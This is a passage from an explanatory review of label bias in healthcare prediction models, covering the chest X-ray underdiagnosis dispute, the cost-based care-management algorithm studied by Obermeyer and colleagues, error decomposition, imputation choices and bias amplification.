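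The reversal depends on doctors using information that the model lacks and on their bias taking the form of a different threshold for each group. Rambachan and Roth also assume that recorded outcomes are correct. The model must also be able to use or infer group membership, because otherwise the gap may move in either direction.

The theory of undertesting leaves out information that doctors use but don't record. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens assume that the features include every direct cause of the illness, as do Chang and Wiens (2024) in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*. Under this assumption, tested and untested patients with the same record have the same risk, so training on tested patients alone would give the right answer on average. All of the harm would come from counting untested patients as healthy. Rambachan and Roth agree that this practice passes bias on, so their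 account differs from the theory of undertesting mainly on the obvious repair, which is to drop the untested patients. Doctors clearly act on things they don't write down, such as how a patient looks, so this repair probably overcorrects in at least some hospitals.

### The chest X-ray dispute

It is hard to establish from ordinary records that a model repeats doctors' missed diagnoses, as a dispute about chest X-rays shows. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on each of three public image collections and on all three combined. The collections held 371,858 images from the Boston hospital that supplies the MIMIC database, 223,648 from Stanford and 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Software produced the labels by searching radiologists' reports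 for diseases.

The researchers focused on the label "no finding", which means that the report mentioned none of the listed diseases. They counted an underdiagnosis whenever the model predicted "no finding" for an image whose label showed disease, using one cut-off for all patients. In the Boston data, underdiagnosis was more common among women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients on Medicaid. In the NIH data, it was most common among men and among patients over 80, although the test set had only 37 "no finding" images from people over 80.

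Groups with more underdiagnosis generally had a lower rate of false positives, where the model reported disease in a patient labelled healthy. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that noise alone would have raised both error rates, so the model must be selectively erring towards calling patients in these groups healthy.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, objected that the design could not establish this. The researchers split each collection at random into training and test images, so any disease that doctors missed would be missing from the test labels too. A model that had learned to repeat the doctors' mistakes would match those labels and might show no gap, while a model that correctly detected the missed disease would differ from them and look unfair. Reading the gap as underdiagnosis requires assuming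 that the test labels are right, but then the training labels are right as well, and the model had no bias to learn from them.

The logic is sound, but an accurate model tested against inaccurate labels would not produce the pattern in the Boston data. If the model were detecting disease that doctors had missed in Black patients, each detection would count as a false positive. False positives would then be more common among Black patients, but the study found them less common in the groups with more underdiagnosis.

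Bernhardt and colleagues' other explanation, that the share of people who are ill differs between groups, fits better. In the Stanford data, 7% of White women over 40 had "no finding", compared with 9% of Asian and Black women. Among women under 40, the shares were 15% for White, 14% for Asian and 21% for Black patients. With a single cut-off, differences like these can produce the whole pattern. Suppose that 100 younger and 100 older patients have equally ambiguous X-rays, and that 60 of the younger and 30 of the older patients are healthy. A model that infers age from the image would score "no finding" at 0.6 for the younger patients and 0.3 for the older ones. With a cut-off of 0.5, it would call all of the younger patients healthy, including 40 who are ill, and none of the older ones. Underdiagnosis would be higher and false alarms lower among the younger patients, even though every label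 was correct.

One of the original results supports this reading. Among patients whom the model classified as healthy, women were less likely than men to have disease, and younger people were less likely than older ones. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues attributed this to differences in how common disease was.

The quality of the labels was also a problem. Bernhardt and colleagues cite a benchmark in which the software had an F1 score of 0.76 for "no finding" when compared with radiologists' annotations. F1 combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of true instances the software finds, and a perfect score is 1. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) cites a score of only 0.54 for the Boston images. *CheXclusion* (2020), an earlier study of the same kind of model, described such labels as "silver" at best.

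Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues (2022) raised a related objection in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues published a joint reply to both letters. Their original paper had acknowledged that the labels might contain the same bias as the model. It also argued that underdiagnosis rates should be equal even where disease is less common, because a sick patient whom the model calls healthy may go without treatment whatever the reason. The researchers saw problems with using separate cut-offs, which are hard to estimate for small groups and depend on how people report their race. Their argument is a reasonable case for caring about the gap, but it doesn't show that the model learned the gap from doctors' missed diagnoses or made those worse.

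A stronger test would use a model that had never learned from disease labels and check it against labels from people who had examined the images. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. Their main model, CheXzero, learned by matching Boston X-rays with the text of their reports. They tested it on 666 Stanford images labelled by radiologists and compared it with three radiologists who had assessed the same images. For the three conditions they highlighted, including fluid around the lungs, the model was about as accurate overall as the radiologists or better, but its rate of missed disease differed more between groups than theirs did.

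This largely answers the objection about circular test labels, since the labels came from radiologists and the images from a different hospital. Annotators may make systematic errors, but they would struggle to judge patients differently by race if they saw only the images. When Yang and colleagues asked three radiologists to guess patients' race from 480 X-rays, the radiologists did barely better than chance. They were much better at identifying sex, so it is harder to rule out that annotators judge men and women differently.

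The objection about prevalence still applies. Yang and colleagues found that the prevalence of conditions in the Boston data differed significantly between groups, and they did not set a separate cut-off for each group. Comparing the model with radiologists on the same patients helps, because prevalence is then the same for both. However, the gap in missed disease also depends on how many false alarms are accepted to avoid missing cases, and this may have differed between the radiologists and the model.

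The Stanford test is also small. If it has the same racial mix as the full collection, only about 36 of its 666 images came from Black patients, and even fewer of those show any one condition. The paper reports p-values as low as 10⁻²⁰⁶, which cannot reflect the uncertainty in samples of this size.

The original criticism applies more strongly to the results from larger test sets. In the Boston images, the underdiagnosis rates of women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by about 20 percentage points, but software had extracted the labels from reports. On 39,053 physician-labelled images from a Spanish collection, the gap between the same two age bands exceeded 20 points for 45 of 48 findings. The largest gap, 100 points, was for tracheostomy tubes. Doctors seem unlikely to overlook a breathing tube in the neck in one age group, so small numbers or the choice of cut-off may explain that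 gap.

Yang and colleagues also compared CheXzero with a conventional model trained on disease labels. CheXzero had smaller gaps on the Boston test images but generally larger ones on images from elsewhere. If faulty disease labels were the main cause of the gaps, we would expect a model trained without them to have smaller gaps everywhere. But the comparison doesn't rule out radiologists' missed diagnoses as a cause, because the reports CheXzero learned from would also omit any disease the radiologists had missed.

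### Finding the missing cases

Better evidence must come from a source other than the ordinary label. In a chart review, experts reread a sample of records and decide what each label should have been. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* used a sample of 1,200 reports that software had marked "no finding", with about 200 for each combination of sex and ethnicity. A radiologist read the text of each report without seeing the X-ray or any other information about the patient. This is a good way to compare the software's errors across groups, but it cannot detect the original radiologist's errors, because a report by someone who overlooked a tumour would not mention it.

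Experts can also judge outcomes that nobody observed. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* applies this approach to recovery after cardiac arrest. Expert opinion provides information that more ordinary data could not, but experts who share the treating doctors' assumptions may repeat those doctors' mistakes.

Examining a random sample of patients avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on anyone suspecting a need. In the worked example, 800 patients in each group have no recorded need. If the auditor had 200 of them in each group independently examined, she would expect to find none in need in group A and about 25 in group B. She could then estimate that staff had missed around 100 cases in group B, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 63 to 137. These 400 examinations would reveal an error that could stay hidden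 in a database of any size. The test has to be safe and cheap enough to give to people with no apparent need for it, which rules out many procedures.

A hospital with a limited budget can choose whom to test. *Hidden Tails* (2026) proposes ranking the possible tests by how much each would reduce uncertainty about a model's risks, relative to its cost.

Routine care occasionally tests nearly every patient. Chang and Wiens assembled 5,301 patients from MIMIC-III, about 90% of whom had had a blood culture, and treated their recorded sepsis outcomes as true. Cohorts like this are useful for checking methods but provide little information about emergency departments, where most patients have no culture.

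A second measure of illness can also expose a faulty label, provided that the same bias doesn't affect both. Joseph and colleagues used this approach when they compared triage ratings with doctors' later evaluations. Blood tests involve less judgement, but somebody still has to decide to order them. *Potential source of bias in AI models* examines whether the chance of having a test for lactate, a marker of sepsis severity, varies with patients' sex, language and race.

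Analysts can also compare how often each group's tests come back positive. In the bedside example, 36% of group A's tests and 60% of group B's found an infection, which suggests that doctors wanted stronger signs before testing group B. But the rates can also differ when doctors apply the same standard to both groups, if one group has more patients far above it. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens recommend threshold tests, which try to estimate the standard itself for each group.

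**Modelling how labels get recorded.** Researchers without outside evidence can correct for the recording process by making assumptions about it. Chang and Wiens first train a model on tested patients and separately estimate every patient's chance of being tested. They then give each untested patient a provisional label equal to the model's current estimate of her risk. Next, they refit the model so that its estimates match the labels and, when multiplied by the chance of a test, also match the recorded outcomes. They repeat these last two steps until the estimates settle.

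To check their method, Chang and Wiens hid some of the labels in the sepsis cohort according to invented testing policies. In the setting they highlighted, the method's median ranking accuracy was 0.620, where 0.5 is guessing. A model trained on the true labels scored 0.633, so the method recovered most of the achievable accuracy, though neither model was good. Three of the eight rival methods produced smaller gaps between Black and White patients than theirs did. Several methods, including theirs, also had smaller gaps than the model trained on the true labels, so a narrower gap is poor evidence that a correction has recovered those labels.

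The invented policies relied on recorded signs of sepsis, so the experiment did not include doctors who act on unrecorded information. Similarly, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that several published methods for dealing with label bias depend on simplifying assumptions.

A sensitivity analysis measures how far the answer changes under different assumptions, so the analyst doesn't have to commit to one set. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that selective labels yield a range of possible answers if decision-makers may have used unrecorded information. To get a single figure, the paper assumes that selection is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same record, and that everyone had some chance of being selected and some of being passed over.

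The ranges can be wide. In the bedside example, doctors found 18 infections among group A's 50 tested patients and 12 among group B's 20. Since nobody tested the others, the true infection rate could be from 18% to 68% in group A and from 12% to 92% in group B. An analyst might reasonably assume that untested patients were no more likely to be infected than tested ones. This narrows the ranges to 18–36% and 12–60%, but they still overlap, so she can't tell which group has the higher infection rate.

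She can also calculate how many unrecorded cases would overturn a conclusion. According to the hospital's records, the model flags 80% of cases in both groups. If it flags one in five of the group B patients whose need staff failed to record, then 40 such patients, or 5% of the 800 in group B with no recorded need, would lower its true detection rate there to 70%. A clinician may know whether 5% is plausible, and examining a random 200 of the 800 would give a rough estimate.

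## The care-management algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness

Finding missing cases usually requires new examinations or assumptions about the patients nobody tested. Occasionally, though, a database already contains a better measure of need than the one a model predicts. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) drew on such a database and on scores from a commercial algorithm widely used in the United States. By industry estimates, health systems applied tools of this type to about 200 million people a year.

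The algorithm helped select patients for a care-management programme, which gives people with complex illnesses extra help such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Each year the algorithm scored every patient using the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who considered whether they would benefit. Nobody considered patients with lower scores, as Obermeyer explained in the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias*.

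### Equal costs, unequal illness

At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse test results than White patients with the same score, with more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher, which the researchers estimate corresponds to a 30% difference in mortality.

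Yet the scores were well calibrated for the label, which was total medical spending in the following year. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

Black and White patients with the same risk score had similar costs but different levels of illness because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, costs were $1,801 lower per year for Black patients. Holding the specific conditions constant reduced the difference to $1,144. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible causes, including transport, work and childcare, discrimination, and distrust of the health system, but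 don't estimate how much each contributes.

Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those with scores above the 97th percentile. If that cut-off selects 3% of the sample, about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of White patients qualified each year. The allocation gap therefore favoured Black patients. The problem appeared only in the severity gap, which is the difference in illness between Black and White patients with the same score. Wu and colleagues later based their method on this comparison.

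### Swapping patients and retraining the model

The study's best-known result is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers calculated this with a simulation that keeps the commercial algorithm's scores but swaps patients across the cut-off. They compare a White patient above the cut-off with a Black patient below it, counting the chronic conditions each had in the year the score was meant to predict. If the Black patient had more, the two swap places. The researchers repeat this until the patients at the margin are equally ill. With about 3,000 places, the change amounts to roughly 860 swaps.

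No hospital could reproduce that result with a better model, because the simulation uses data on illnesses from after the algorithm calculated the scores. The exchanges also go in only one direction, so a very sick White patient just below the cut-off never gets a place. The simulation therefore probably selects more Black patients than a ranking of everyone by actual illness would. The 46.5% is best read as a measure of how large the disparity was.

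In a separate experiment to test the effect of changing the label, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on a random two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in what they predicted, which was total costs, avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays) or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. All three excluded race. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

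| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The starting point here is 14.1% instead of 17.7% because the researchers trained their own cost model on this hospital's patients, while the commercial algorithm was built on national data. The results of the two experiments therefore can't be combined into a single rise from 14.1% to 46.5%.

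Training the algorithm to predict chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The selected patients' share of all spending fell by 4.4 percentage points, but they accounted for almost as much avoidable spending as before. Care-management programmes mainly prevent the crises that send people to hospital, so a hospital interested only in saving money would have had little reason to prefer predicting total costs.

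### What the doctors did with the scores

News reports identified the algorithm as Impact Pro, made by the company Optum. In a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Optum called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", saying that the cost model was only one of many elements in selecting patients and that the doctor's expertise was the most important. The hospital's enrolment records can partly test that defence. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the 1.3% of the sample who enrolled with the patients whom four simulated rules would have enrolled.

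| Rule for filling the programme | Black share of enrolled patients | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| Random choice among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The paper concludes that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% was not statistically significant in its own test. The people who enrolled also had no more chronic illness than randomly chosen patients with similar scores. So there is little evidence that doctors' expertise made up for the faulty label.

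Enrolment also depended on which practice a patient attended, whether she lived in a nursing home and whether her insurance was continuous, so the comparison is not a clean test of doctors' judgement. But the third row suggests how much room there was for improvement. Even with the same cost scores and the same number of people enrolled at each score level, choosing those with the worst predicted health would have raised the Black share to 26.9%.

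### Does the inequality belong to the data or to the model?

The case for blaming the data is that spending was unequal before anyone trained a model. The algorithm didn't use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. A more accurate cost model would have had the same problem, because Black patients did cost less than equally ill white patients. The manufacturer responded similarly, according to Omar in *Unabashed Bias*, emphasizing the algorithm's accuracy for its original purpose and calling on health systems to make sure underserved patients received effective care.

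The case for blaming the model starts with the retraining experiment, in which the researchers changed only the label, keeping the same records, features and training method, and got a very different group of patients. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) attributes these disparities to poor choices of label. In *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison on a synthetic version of the data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. The choice among the three labels changed the share of each outcome found among the selected patients by less than 5 percentage points in most comparisons, but it changed the Black share of selected patients by more than 10 points. They also found that changing the label affected which individuals got a place much more than switching between nearly equally accurate models for the same label.

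The designers' choice to predict cost was understandable, because it was standard practice. Obermeyer and colleagues note that when the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted costs. Insurance claims also record spending reliably, whereas there is no single precise way to measure health.

The split into need, recording and estimation can test both answers if illness and spending are on the same scale. One rough way to do this is to set the White average at 100 for each. White patients averaged 1.20 chronic conditions and $7,540 in annual costs, and Black patients averaged 1.90 conditions and $8,442. This puts Black patients at 158 for illness and 112 for spending. If the number of conditions stands in for true need, the need term is +58 and the recording term is −46. The estimation term must be much smaller, since Black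 patients cost only 3% to 4% more than White patients at the two score levels above. (The calculation assumes that need rises in proportion to the number of conditions, and it describes the average patient, not the top 3%.)

Almost all of the distortion is therefore in the recording term, but that term depends on which entry the designer chose as the label. If she had chosen chronic conditions, the term would be zero in this calculation, even with the same database. The arithmetic can show that the training procedure was not at fault, but it can't show how to divide responsibility between the people who created the records and the designer who chose the label.

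The retraining experiment showed that, at this hospital, a better choice of label would have removed 12.6 points of the distortion in the Black share. Any error that remains under the best available label comes from the data. Some probably does remain, because Black patients had fewer outpatient visits a year than White patients (4.31 against 4.94) and so perhaps fewer chances for a doctor to diagnose a chronic condition.

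How much inequality the algorithm added also depends on the baseline. It added little relative to recorded spending, but relative to illness it greatly understated Black patients' needs. The study has no data on enrolment without the scores, so it can't show whether the algorithm did better or worse than the hospital's earlier way of filling the programme.

The spending gap was already in the data, but the algorithm's designers chose to treat spending as a measure of need. As a result, patients who had received less care in the past had lower priority for extra care in the future. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* that algorithms trained on mismeasured proxies can both reproduce racial bias and scale it up.

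The choice of features can also affect which patients are selected. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) trained two models to predict costs on the same synthetic data. One used 150 features, including past spending, age, sex and race, while the other used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the smaller model enrolled more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients overall.

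Including past spending improves the prediction of costs but can make the ranking of patients by need less accurate. Of two equally ill patients, the one who spent less last year will probably spend less next year, so a model that uses past spending ranks her lower even though her need is the same. Without that feature, the model gives the two patients similar scores and overestimates the costs of the one with poorer access to care. This estimation error partly cancels the recording error. The larger model included race and the commercial algorithm did not, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to the commercial product.

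A programme should go to the patients it would help, and Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume these are the patients with the greatest needs. Even a perfect record of illness would therefore not be quite the right target. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) distinguishes this problem from the use of a poor proxy. If a nurse's visits keep a patient well, the patient's records will show mild illness, although she would have been very ill without the visits. A better label can't completely solve this, because nobody observes what would have happened without them. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks and ruled out a large effect of the programme on the health measures they used, so the problem was probably minor in their study.

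### A different label for postpartum depression

Developers of models for depression after childbirth face a similar choice of label. Many models predict whether a patient's record will contain a depression diagnosis or a prescription to treat it. But women from racial and ethnic minorities are less likely to be screened or treated, and one earlier model of this kind predicted higher risk for White women than for Black women even after its developers had tried to remove the bias.

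Wong, Saini and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders*, predicted the results of screening questionnaires instead. Their hospital, Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, routinely screens every patient after a live birth, so the label doesn't depend on a doctor suspecting depression. Among 19,430 patients, those from minority groups were more likely than non-Hispanic White patients to screen positive, with odds ratios of 1.47 on one questionnaire and 1.38 on the other. The models also flagged minority patients more often, by an average of 23.8 percentage points, and missed a smaller share of those who screened positive, by 18.4 points.

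These results reverse the usual pattern, but they don't isolate the effect of the label. Wong and colleagues did not train a second set of models to predict diagnoses for the same patients, as Obermeyer and colleagues had done with costs. The models were also weak, with ranking accuracy between 0.602 and 0.635. The 23.8-point gap is suspiciously large, because an odds ratio of 1.47 corresponds to a difference of at most about 10 points in how often two groups screen positive. This comparison is rough, since 23.8 is an average over several groups, but the models seem to have exaggerated the difference in the label. They used race as a feature, so a modest difference in risk could have moved many patients in one group across the cut-off, as in the hiring example. The lower rate of missed cases may therefore result partly from flagging far more minority patients.

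Wong and colleagues also tried reweighing, a standard technique that changes how much each patient counts in training so that group and outcome are no longer associated. It reduced the gap in the share of patients flagged to 2.2 points. Minority patients had previously had the lower rate of missed cases, but after reweighing their rate was slightly higher, by 1.8 points. The researchers warn that this kind of correction can reintroduce bias against minority patients because it tries to remove a real difference in how often they screen positive.

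The questionnaire has its own label bias. Earlier studies found that low-income Black women in cities reported milder symptoms than other women with equivalent diagnoses. Wong and colleagues argue that this bias is easier to correct than missing diagnoses, because a hospital can lower the score that counts as a positive screen. Their argument is reasonable if someone has compared the questionnaire with full clinical interviews in each group and knows how far to lower the score.

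### Cost-based algorithms since 2019

The first known attempt to repair the care-management algorithm came before the study was published. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with Obermeyer and colleagues on a version that kept the same features and training process but predicted a combination of health and cost. In a test, this version cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The study describes putting the improvements into the product as a goal. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) cites the work as evidence that choosing the label carefully can, at least in some circumstances, fix or prevent label bias.

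Regulators and politicians reacted quickly. New York's financial services and health departments told Optum's parent company that the results were "unlawful in New York", according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York Insurance Regulator to Probe Optum Algorithm for Racial Bias* (2019). Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker asked two federal agencies and five large health companies what they were doing about biased algorithms (announcement from Wyden's office). At least one other vendor, Milliman, began testing its own models for the same problem (Milliman, 2020).

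It is much less clear how far practice changed. In October 2020 the health news site STAT reported similar bias in multiple algorithms at hospitals across the country, according to the Health Policy Institute of Ohio (2020). Obermeyer (2024) told the Senate in written testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today" and that many developers still described predictions of cost as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs". Obermeyer proposed that public insurance programmes pay only for algorithms whose developers are open about what the algorithms predict, and that independent data be used to check those predictions overall and in protected groups. The testimony discloses that Obermeyer co-founded a company that offers such checks. It doesn't estimate how many hospitals still use cost-based scores or how many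 have switched to a measure of health.

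## How a trained model widens or narrows the gaps in its data

In the care-management data, changing the label nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. Training can also change the gaps between groups when the label stays the same. The number of patients from each group, the features, the type of model and how its builders fill in missing values all affect how accurate the scores are for each group.

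### Noise, statistical bias and variance

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, study the error gap, the difference between groups in how often, or by how much, a model's predictions miss the recorded outcome. They assume that outcome is correct and do not examine label bias.

They imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a new random sample of patients. A group's average error then has up to three parts. Noise is the error that would remain even with the best possible predictions from the available features. Statistical bias, which has nothing to do with prejudice, is the error that arises because the model's typical prediction differs from the best possible one. Variance is the error that arises because predictions change with the sample. Subtracting one group's error from the other's gives:

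error gap = gap in noise + gap in statistical bias + gap in variance

Suppose a hospital trains a model on 900 patients from group A and 100 from group B. Half of each group deteriorates. The model's only input is a blood test, which is positive for half of each group. In group A, 90% of patients who test positive deteriorate, compared with 10% of those who test negative. The test is less informative in group B, where the figures are 70% and 30%.

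A simple model that ignores group assigns a score of about 0.88 to everyone with a positive test and 0.12 to everyone with a negative one, because most of the patients in its data come from group A. A more flexible model estimates the risks separately for each group. The table gives the average squared difference between score and outcome.

| Part of the error | A, simple model | B, simple model | A, flexible model | B, flexible model |
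|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.0900 | 0.2100 | 0.0900 | 0.2100 |
| Statistical bias | 0.0004 | 0.0324 | 0 | 0 |
| Variance | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0042 |
| **Total** | **0.0906** | **0.2426** | **0.0902** | **0.2142** |

The flexible model cuts the error gap from 0.152 to 0.124. Training it on more patients from group B would remove most of the 0.004 that comes from variance. The other 0.12 is noise, and only a more informative feature can reduce it.

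Separate estimates can do worse than shared ones when a group is very small. With ten patients from group B instead of 100, the variance of that group's separate estimates (0.042) would slightly exceed the statistical bias it replaced (0.039). Chen and colleagues saw something similar in preliminary tests, where fitting a separate model for each group raised the error rates of both groups.

They also prove that if noise differs between groups, no model can equalize the errors without new information or predictions that are worse than the best possible ones for somebody. Methods that force error rates to match therefore usually do it by adding statistical bias or variance. Some of them randomize part of the predictions, which Chen and colleagues consider unethical in tasks such as scoring how ill a patient is. (For yes-or-no predictions the formula has a complication. Where the typical prediction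 is wrong, chance variation sometimes makes it right, so variance there lowers the error.)

The error gap is different from the estimation term in the earlier split of the allocation gap. In this example, both models give each group an average score of 0.5, which matches the recorded rate, so the estimation term is zero for both. The allocation gap can also move in the opposite direction from the error gap. If the hospital gives a monitored bed to everyone who scores at least 0.8, the simple model selects half of each group, while the flexible model selects half of group A and nobody from group B. The more accurate model widens the allocation gap from 0 to 50 percentage points because the test can't identify anyone in group B as at very high risk.

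### Finding the source of an error gap

Analysts can estimate variance by retraining a model on resampled data. Noise and statistical bias are hard to tell apart when there are many features, although noise cancels out in a comparison of two models on the same patients. Chen and colleagues also use learning curves. They retrain on larger and larger samples and fit a curve of the form:

error = α × n^(−β) + δ

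Here n is the number of training records, and δ is the level at which the error flattens out, which consists of noise and any statistical bias that more data won't remove. The researchers used American census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. The gap between men and women in the share of high earners the model missed fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. They estimate that it would settle at about 4 percentage points with unlimited data. Among people in executive and managerial jobs, the model missed 41.2% of the high-earning women and 15.7% of the high-earning men, so finer job categories might reduce the remaining gap.

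One study used the notes of 25,879 adults in MIMIC-III to predict death in hospital. Group size alone did not explain the model's errors. White patients made up 70.8% of the data, but the model was most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4%. Hispanic and Black patients died at similar rates (10.3% and 10.9%), yet the model's error rates for them differed widely. Some of the largest gaps between ethnic groups were among patients with particular illnesses. Error rates ranged from 0.12 to 0.30 across groups for cancer patients, and from 0.05 to 0.20 for heart patients.

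More training data lowered the error in every group and narrowed some of the differences between groups. Chen and colleagues conclude that collecting more data is often enough to improve fairness, but they subsampled existing records and extrapolated, so their claim depends on error continuing to follow the fitted curves. They also don't report how much of the hospital gap came from each source.

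The mortality model that Röösli and colleagues tested also had mixed results. In Boston, patients on Medicaid and patients with private insurance died at almost the same rate (8.5% and 8.3%), but the model was distinctly worse at ranking Medicaid patients by risk. It also did worse for Black patients than for White patients. When the researchers retrained it on records from Stanford, its ranking of Black patients fell even further behind its ranking of every other ethnic group. Only 354 of the 6,407 Stanford stays were by Black patients, against 2,016 of 21,339 in Boston, so variance is a plausible cause. It can't be the whole explanation, because the original Boston model had also ranked Black patients poorly at Stanford. After retraining, the average predicted risk was closer to the actual death rate for Black patients than for any other group. As in the blood test example, a model can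 predict a group's average risk well and still be poor at identifying which members are at higher risk.

### Filling in missing values

Most models need a value for every feature, so builders must impute (fill in) missing values. They usually choose an imputation method by its effect on overall accuracy. Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) examined how that choice affects different groups in *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*.

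Three things can cause one group's records to have different missing values from another's. Its members may have less access to care. Guidelines may tell doctors to order a test only when they see symptoms typical of another group. Or doctors may record a value only when they expect it to be abnormal. A missing value means something different in each case, and researchers can't fully distinguish the cases from the database alone.

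Jeanselme and colleagues compared four methods:

- The median method puts the population's middle value in every blank.
- MICE, short for multiple imputation using chained equations, predicts each missing value from the patient's other values and repeats the process to produce ten completed datasets.
- Group MICE also uses group membership to predict the missing values.
- The last method adds markers to Group MICE that tell the model which values were missing.

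After each one they trained the same simple type of model, a logistic regression.

The researchers simulated 10,100 patients, of whom about 100 belonged to a marginalised group whose illness showed up differently in two measurements. They deleted values of the second measurement according to each scenario and repeated this 100 times. When the marginalised group had less access to care, all the methods for filling in the missing values led to similar overall accuracy, but MICE and Group MICE differed by 0.1 in how accurately the model ranked patients within that group (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). This difference barely affected overall accuracy because the group was only 1% of the patients.

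Group MICE gave the smaller gap in that scenario, while plain MICE did better when ill-fitting guidelines caused the missing values. Neither had a clear advantage when doctors recorded only suspicious values. Adding the markers to Group MICE helped in the last scenario but hurt in the first. The textbook advice to include more information when imputing therefore doesn't reliably help the smaller group.

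The researchers then used 67 laboratory tests from the first day in intensive care to predict which of 36,296 MIMIC-III patients would die within the following week. They chose death partly because misdiagnosis is less likely to distort it. Black patients averaged 5.24 test orders on the first day and other patients averaged 5.86, although the variety of tests was about the same, so Black patients' most recent results were probably older.

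MICE and Group MICE were almost equally accurate overall, at 0.742 and 0.738. But if the hospital gave priority care to the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk, Group MICE would prioritise half as many Black patients as MICE and double the gap in missed deaths to their disadvantage. Group MICE also produced the smallest gap in missed deaths between women and men, so an auditor who checked only sex would have preferred it.

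The exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain. The test set had only about 3,630 patients, and few of them can have been Black patients who died. The researchers resampled that one test set, which doesn't show how much the results would change with different training patients. But the experiment shows that a routine preparatory step can shift care from one group to another while the label, the records and the overall accuracy stay almost the same.

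### Bias amplification and its limits

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, propose a general measure of bias amplification, the growth of a group difference between the records and a model's predictions. It starts with one subtraction for each group:

change = share of the group the model flags − share of the group with the recorded outcome

The change keeps its sign if the group has the outcome more often than it would if group and outcome were unrelated, and the sign is reversed if the group has it less often. The measure is the average of these signed changes over all groups, and over all outcomes if the model predicts several. With two groups and one outcome, it equals half the amount by which the gap grows from the records to the predictions.

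*Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (Wang, Weiner and colleagues, 2024) applied two scores for predicting unplanned readmission within 30 days, the LACE index and a modified HOSPITAL score, to 1.9 million hospital discharges in Maryland, using each score's existing cut-off.

| Maryland | White patients | Black patients | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded readmissions | 11.1% | 12.8% | 1.6 |
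| Flagged by LACE | 12.9% | 18.6% | 5.7 |
| Flagged by modified HOSPITAL | 11.6% | 14.1% | 2.5 |

Amplification by Wang and Russakovsky's formula is about 2.0 points for LACE and 0.4 points for HOSPITAL. LACE flags more people overall, so the cut-offs account for some of the difference.

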